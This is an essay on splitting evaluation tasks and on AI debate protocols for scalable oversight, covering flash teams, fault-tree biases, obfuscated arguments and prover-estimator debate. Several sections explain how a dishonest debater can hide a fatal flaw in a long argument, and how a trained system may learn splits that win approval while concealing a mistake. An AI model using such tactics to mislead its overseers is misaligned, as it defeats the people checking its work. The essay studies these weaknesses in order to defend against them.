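When people already understand how the parts fit together, they can plan the split in advance. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes software that guides online specialists through a planned sequence of linked tasks and manages the handoffs between them. In a controlled experiment, 22 specialists worked in six teams on interface design, user research and web development, starting from a rough sketch. Some teams followed a planned sequence, while the others had the same software but organised themselves within a single 13-hour block.

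The teams with a plan averaged 13 hours and 2 minutes of work, compared with 23 hours and 47 minutes for the self-managed teams. Even the slowest planned team used fewer hours than the fastest self-managed one. With only six teams, the result was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and working hours don't show which teams produced better designs. The result is still good evidence against the idea that splitting a task always adds more work than it saves.

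But this was probably a favourable case. Designing, testing and building a web page are familiar stages, so the organisers could write a sensible plan before anyone started. A later project on software development and game production let online organisations rearrange themselves as they worked, which matters when people discover partway through that they need a different split.

A fixed list of evaluation questions can have the same weakness as a fixed plan. Suppose someone checking log files at the veterinary practice realises that an intruder could get the client records from the backup server. If the list can't change, they can only finish judging the log line. The discovery is useful only if the coordinator can add new questions and reopen ones that others have already answered.

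### Judgement that remains in the pieces

Splitting a question may produce smaller questions that still need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues, who raised this problem in a 2026 paper, argue that a fuzzy task isn't necessarily a hard one. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is difficult to define exactly what makes something look like one. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when human judgement about them is systematically wrong.

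Work that looks like routine engineering can require such judgements. In red teaming, testers try to provoke a model into behaving badly. An AI agent can write and run the code for these tests, but a person or an AI still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret the model's actions and how to present the results. A coordinator can make each decision a separate leaf, but the evaluator of that leaf still has to make it. One misjudgement about how much an experiment matters could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on it.

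Bowkis and colleagues say that current protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Splitting can still help without this if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how far that is true of alignment research. Making a question shorter doesn't necessarily make it easier to judge. "Is this experiment relevant?" takes a few seconds to read, but answering it well may require a theory of how models behave.

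Even when each piece is easier to judge than the whole, the combined verdict may be less accurate. Suppose an expert answers a whole question correctly 60 per cent of the time, while people answer each of its ten subquestions correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the verdict is right only when all ten answers are right, and the errors are independent, it will be right about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To match the expert, people would have to get each subquestion right about 95 per cent of the time. The requirement is less strict when some mistakes don't affect the verdict, but the pieces may still need to be much easier than the whole.

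Experts can also be wrong together for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous ether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Scientists often correct such mistakes when later experiments expose them. But if people wrongly judge a powerful AI system to be safe, they may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

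### What people can see beforehand

People can sometimes foresee that a task will split badly. Before anyone had played Ought's programming relay, Shah predicted that players would lose most of their time explaining things to each other. He thought one puzzle might take more than 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns, and might never be solved. He was right that catching up would take a lot of time. But he also thought a 45-minute puzzle would be much more feasible, and players left most puzzles of roughly that length unsolved.

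The critic who proposed the compound-interest model also predicted, with 85 per cent confidence, that Ought would fail to show people solving the hardest exercise in a textbook through a tree of questions, if each person was new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes. Before writing the essays, the critic would have put the chance at 50 to 60 per cent.

Such a failure wouldn't show that the exercise was impossible to split. One participant in a discussion of the prediction said that Ought had probably never expected a small group to succeed without extra help. It had long talked about much larger trees, in which software would do some of the splitting. It also tended to choose tests whose success would support a case for safety, even if their failure proved little. According to Wentworth, Christiano said in 2019 that he would return to more foundational research if Ought's experiments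 failed, and by 2022 he had basically done so. He may have done this because of what he learned from the experiments, or for other reasons.

Noticing that a particular split is incomplete seems to be harder. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using tree diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group of mechanics saw a full tree with seven main branches, including the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree with three branches removed.

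A mechanic who noticed that branches were missing from the tree should have moved their cases to "all other problems". For instance, if the first group had put 40 cases in the three removed branches and five in "all other problems", the second group should have put 45 there. In fact, both mechanics and college students were quite insensitive to what was missing. The mechanics repaired cars for a living, and the tree even had a branch for anything it left out. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar network would have less to help them notice a gap.

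Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when it was presented as two. At the veterinary practice, splitting the servers into four questions but keeping the routers as a single question might make the servers seem more important without adding any evidence about them.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people put too little under "all other problems". People may not think of causes that aren't on the page. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and count it under one of the remaining branches. Or they may find the tree credible and assume its author included everything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story's credibility and, separately, observed people coming up with causes.

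The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the missing causes don't come to mind, evaluators could list their own before they see the tree. If the categories are unclear, the coordinator could define them more clearly. If people trust the tree too much, the coordinator could tell them it may have gaps.

A supervisor could also ask two people to split the same question separately and compare the results. Suppose one lists 20 routes into a network, the other lists 15, and ten routes are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's routes. If their 15 routes are also about half of all the routes, there are about 30 in total, and about five are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. But two reviewers with the same training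 may tend to find the same routes, which would make the estimate too low.

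## Can whoever proposes the split hide a flaw in it?

A careless split can miss a flaw, as when GPT-5-mini divided a conversation with a malicious tutor into ten questions about gardening. The danger is greater when the system under evaluation proposes the split. Supervisors may have to allow this, because people are often bad at dividing unfamiliar problems, and the system that did the work may be the only one that knows how its parts fit together. But if training rewards a system for getting its work approved, the system will tend to learn whatever splits win approval, including ones in which nobody can find the mistake. This can happen without the system planning it.

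Debate is supposed to guard against this, because Alice's opponent, Bob, has an incentive to point out the flawed part of her split. But with limited computing power, he may not know which part is flawed.

### Debates about icebergs and trains

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

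The dishonest debaters had several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules made them state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Some made claims that were all true but misleading together, so opponents gained the right to challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion. Others used a vague word and decided later what it meant. In that case, the opponent could question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word appeared. (With an AI debater, a saved copy could play the teammate's role.)

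One trick still worked after all these changes. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they were studying.

Their recipe is simplest in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, that seems about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

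1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

One of these must be wrong. If A is false, the first is wrong, and if A is true, the second is. But someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Alice can then defend each of the two claims in the same way, using a new coin-flip claim each time. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 small claims, of which exactly one is false.

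In physics, the claim also has to look relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing one that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

### An easy question with hard parts

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that somebody made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is composite (not prime), using tests that don't need to find its factors. Finding the factors of such a number is far harder, and much of modern encryption depends on that difficulty.

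Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so in a tidied version of the example she makes two claims:

1. The number has no factor in the lower part of the range up to its square root.
2. It has no factor in the upper part.

Alice places the boundary so that both parts seem equally likely to contain a factor. Bob knows from the fast test that one claim is false, but he doesn't know which. Whichever part he guesses, Alice splits it in two and he has to guess again. After about 1,000 splits they reach a single number, which the judge can test with one division. Bob reaches the factor only if he guesses right every time, and if he could do that reliably, he could break the encryption.

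When Alice gave a false count of primes, Bob could catch her by repeated halving because he could count the primes in each half himself. Here he can answer the root question easily, but Alice has split it into questions that neither of them can answer.

### Why knowing that there is a flaw isn't enough

Bob can tell the judge that Alice's argument contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then has to decide whether to accept such an objection, and neither choice works.

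If an objector has to point to the mistake, Bob loses and the judge accepts that a composite number is prime. But if a general objection is enough, a dishonest Bob can use it against any long argument, including a correct one. For example, when Alice honestly presents a proof that the fast test works, he can say that one of its steps must be wrong but that he isn't sure which.

Spot checks don't help much to distinguish an obfuscated argument from a sound one, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument is right. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

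Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate. The honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof, so failing to find a mistake in the proof means more. Their physics arguments had no such obvious difference in difficulty. Honest arguments there were also long, and one wrong step could ruin them. In each of two honest examples, the researchers had written out about 30 claims and completed less than half of the argument. The largest disagreement in the finished parts was between a probability of about 100 per cent and one of 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which is probably too much to ask.

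An expert can know that a conclusion is wrong without seeing where the argument for it fails. Experts often rely on concepts and instincts that they have built up over many problems. An argument that a layperson can follow has to do without these shortcuts, so it may be much longer and have a completely different structure. The expert's instincts are then little help in checking its individual steps.

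The evidence from the physics debates is suggestive but limited. The report gives examples, not win rates. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Five years later, Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe wouldn't work for every claim. She also thought her honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

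Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Researchers have tried both approaches in later protocols.

### Writing everything down

The first answer is to keep the argument small enough to search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduces a form of debate in which the honest side can always win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which were a difficulty for the original debate.

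The drawback is that the debaters must write out the complete argument, in a form that a person could judge, before anyone looks for a flaw. Alice can no longer claim that some enormous range contains no factor and leave the details for later. She would have to write out the check of every possible factor, which would take longer than the age of the universe. Bob has time to read any argument that she can finish writing.

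This also rules out many honest arguments. For a large code change, Alice would need to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For Sumner's port of Bun, the documentation might be longer than the port. Ordinary debate doesn't require all this documentation because the debaters expand only the branch they disagree about.

### Asking the objector for probabilities

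The second answer is prover-estimator debate, which keeps the small, expanding argument but changes Bob's task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, in a July 2026 revision of a 2025 paper. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each claim is, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

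1. Alice says whether the root claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make it depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
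4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the claim above and compares the result with Bob's first probability. Alice gains points if the two differ in the direction she named, and loses points if they differ in the other.
5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the last level a person judges the claim directly. Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's probability was from the truth and whether she named the right direction.

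Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Each round is worth several times as much as the one before, so a player's gains from earlier rounds can't make up for being caught in a late one.

Suppose Alice claims that the veterinary practice could restore its client records from last night's backup. She gives three subclaims, and the claim holds if at least two of them do:

- A test this morning restored a record for every client.
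- The backup program reported no errors.
- A second program compared the copy with the originals and found no differences.

All three are true. To keep the sums simple, suppose the person's verdict counts in full, the comparison in step 4 counts a quarter as much, and the opening reward is at most a sixteenth of a point. The table shows what Alice earns on average if she always tells the truth.

| What Bob says | Opening | Comparison | Person's verdict | Total for Alice |
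|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the root claim and every subclaim | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 60% for the root claim, 100% for the subclaims | 0.0375 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| 60% for everything | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4375 |

In the second row, Bob contradicts himself, because the root claim can't be at 60 per cent if all three subclaims are certain. In the third row, he avoids this by saying that the subclaims are either all true or all false. But then Alice picks the restore test and says that 60 per cent is too low, and the receptionist opens the restored file. In both cases Bob saves 0.025 points at the start and loses more later, so he does best by telling the truth.

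### When neither side can find the mistake

Suppose Alice claims that the 617-digit number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors into three parts that seem equally likely to contain one, and claims that each part contains none. All three subclaims must be true for the number to be prime, and Bob knows that exactly one is false.

He gives the root claim a probability of zero and the first subclaim a probability of two-thirds. If the first subclaim is true, the second has a probability of one-half, and if both are true, the third must be false. These answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. On its own, each subclaim has a two-thirds probability of being true.

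Alice now has to name a subclaim and a direction. If she says Bob's probability is too low, she gains a third of a point when the subclaim is true, which happens two times in three, and loses two-thirds of a point when it is false. On average she gains nothing, and saying "too high" is no better. She can't score because she doesn't know where the flaw is, although not knowing protected her in ordinary debate.

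*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a code change that puts everything into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer can give the code a low probability of working without having to find a bug.

### What the theorems promise

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice can be sure of a positive average reward, however much computing power Bob has, if she knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable way to split the claim. Soundness means that for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward low with not much more computing power than she has. This holds even if her split is unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims.

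The soundness proof shows that a good Bob exists. It constructs his probabilities by repeatedly correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody can run that procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find such a Bob some other way. The computation he needs in the proof also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, more than quadrupling with each extra one, so Alice has to keep her splits small.

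The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict in any particular debate. That makes it more useful for training than for deciding whether to rely on one network. The guarantee also depends on Bob adapting to Alice's strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

More importantly for hidden flaws, Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she has. If Alice is much stronger or very different, he said, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. In the number example, if Alice secretly knew the factor, she could say that Bob's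 probability of two in three was too low for a subclaim she knew was true, and gain a third of a point every time.

The last step also relies on people. Another reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as finding gloomy claims improbable, and Irving agreed that this is a big issue. A person who misjudges a certain kind of leaf will reward whichever debater steers the debate towards it.

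### Why some true claims lose

The backup argument is stable because a modest error about one subclaim can't overturn the conclusion. Many sound arguments lack this stability. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true. A dishonest Bob says the conclusion is false because exactly one step is wrong, though he doesn't know which one. He therefore gives each step a 99.9 per cent probability of being true.

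Bob's answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. Whichever step she picks, the judge finds it true, and she gains a thousandth of a point. If the argument had contained one hidden flaw, Bob would have given the same probabilities, and Alice would have gained nothing on average. The difference between a sound argument and an obfuscated one is now only a thousandth of a point, compared with 0.0625 for an honest claim that an honest Bob accepts.

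The protocol rejects both the sound argument and the obfuscated one, since accepting the first would mean accepting the second too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true claim, and training should push her to find it. With code, she might provide enough tests to show that the program probably works even if Bob doubts any single test. But if every argument she can find is unstable, she loses even though her claim is true.

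This moves the problem that Barnes and Christiano found but doesn't remove it. They wanted a way to tell honest long, fragile arguments from dishonest ones. Barnes praised the technical work but said it doesn't solve the examples in the original report, and that people could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. That seems a little harsh, since the protocol gives a precise reason to reject such arguments while still accepting stable ones. But the protocol offers little to someone certifying a network, where the natural argument is that every route is closed.

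### The error in the first version

The stability condition limits how much a claim's probability can change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. The paper's 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it measured those changes incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and fixed the error.

The original definition used conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability. In the number example, Bob's conditional probabilities were two-thirds, a half and zero, but his marginal probability for every subclaim was two-thirds.

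In the backup example, suppose Bob can understate the probability of each of the three true subclaims by up to 10 percentage points. If the limit applies to every conditional probability, each subclaim must keep at least a 90 per cent chance even when an earlier one has failed. The chance that two or more fail is then at most 2.8 per cent, so the error in the root claim is smaller than the error allowed in each subclaim. If the limit applies only to marginal probabilities, Bob can give each of the three possible pairs a 5 per cent chance of failing together. Each subclaim still has a 90 per cent chance overall, but the root claim fails 15 per cent of the time.

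The old definition therefore made the two-out-of-three rule look more robust than it was. Under the new definition, a majority rule multiplies Bob's error by less than two, however many subclaims there are, but a rule that requires every subclaim to be true can multiply it by the number of subclaims. With 40 subclaims, understating each by one point can lower the conclusion by 40 points.

The revised paper doesn't apply the correction throughout. Its main text still uses a formula with conditional probabilities and requires errors to shrink from one level to the next. Under the corrected definition, errors can't shrink this way for any split whose subclaims matter, because Bob can always give a small probability to everything failing at once. The proofs in the appendix use marginal probabilities and let errors grow by a limited factor. Their general reasoning doesn't need errors to shrink,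 but the exact figures in the main theorem are hard to rely on until the main text and appendix agree. One of those figures is the number of debates needed for training. If a problem has size *n* and its full argument has about *n*² steps, the theorem says that training gets a useful signal after roughly *n* debates, compared with about *n*² if branches were picked at random.

### Where stable arguments might come from

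Brown-Cohen and colleagues look for stability in independent evidence. If several separate pieces of evidence support each judgement a person has to make, a majority vote among them can still be right when a few of them are wrong. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The theorem that makes this precise also uses the older, stricter requirement on errors.

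Somebody still has to know that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that this requires knowing how the evidence was produced, which can't be established by asking the judges more questions. If ten tests share an assumption but people treat them as independent, the majority vote may give a stable answer to the wrong question.

For some questions, it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau gave the example of whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A debater might argue that the theorem makes the proof shorter or more natural. But an opponent can describe a different proof that is also correct, and much of the argument is then about mathematical taste.

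### Evidence from experiments

The claim that obfuscation arises in practice still rests on the physics debates, which tested an earlier set of rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with prover-estimator debate and leave training language models with it to future work. They cite earlier experiments, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, in which debate showed some signs of making verdicts on standard datasets more accurate.

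Those results provide little evidence about hidden flaws. In 2025 Irving said that experiments since the original report had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes criticised the related habit of testing whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many examples, so each has to be quick and shallow. An obfuscated argument needs space to develop, so a judge who spends a few minutes on each of several hundred short questions may never see one.
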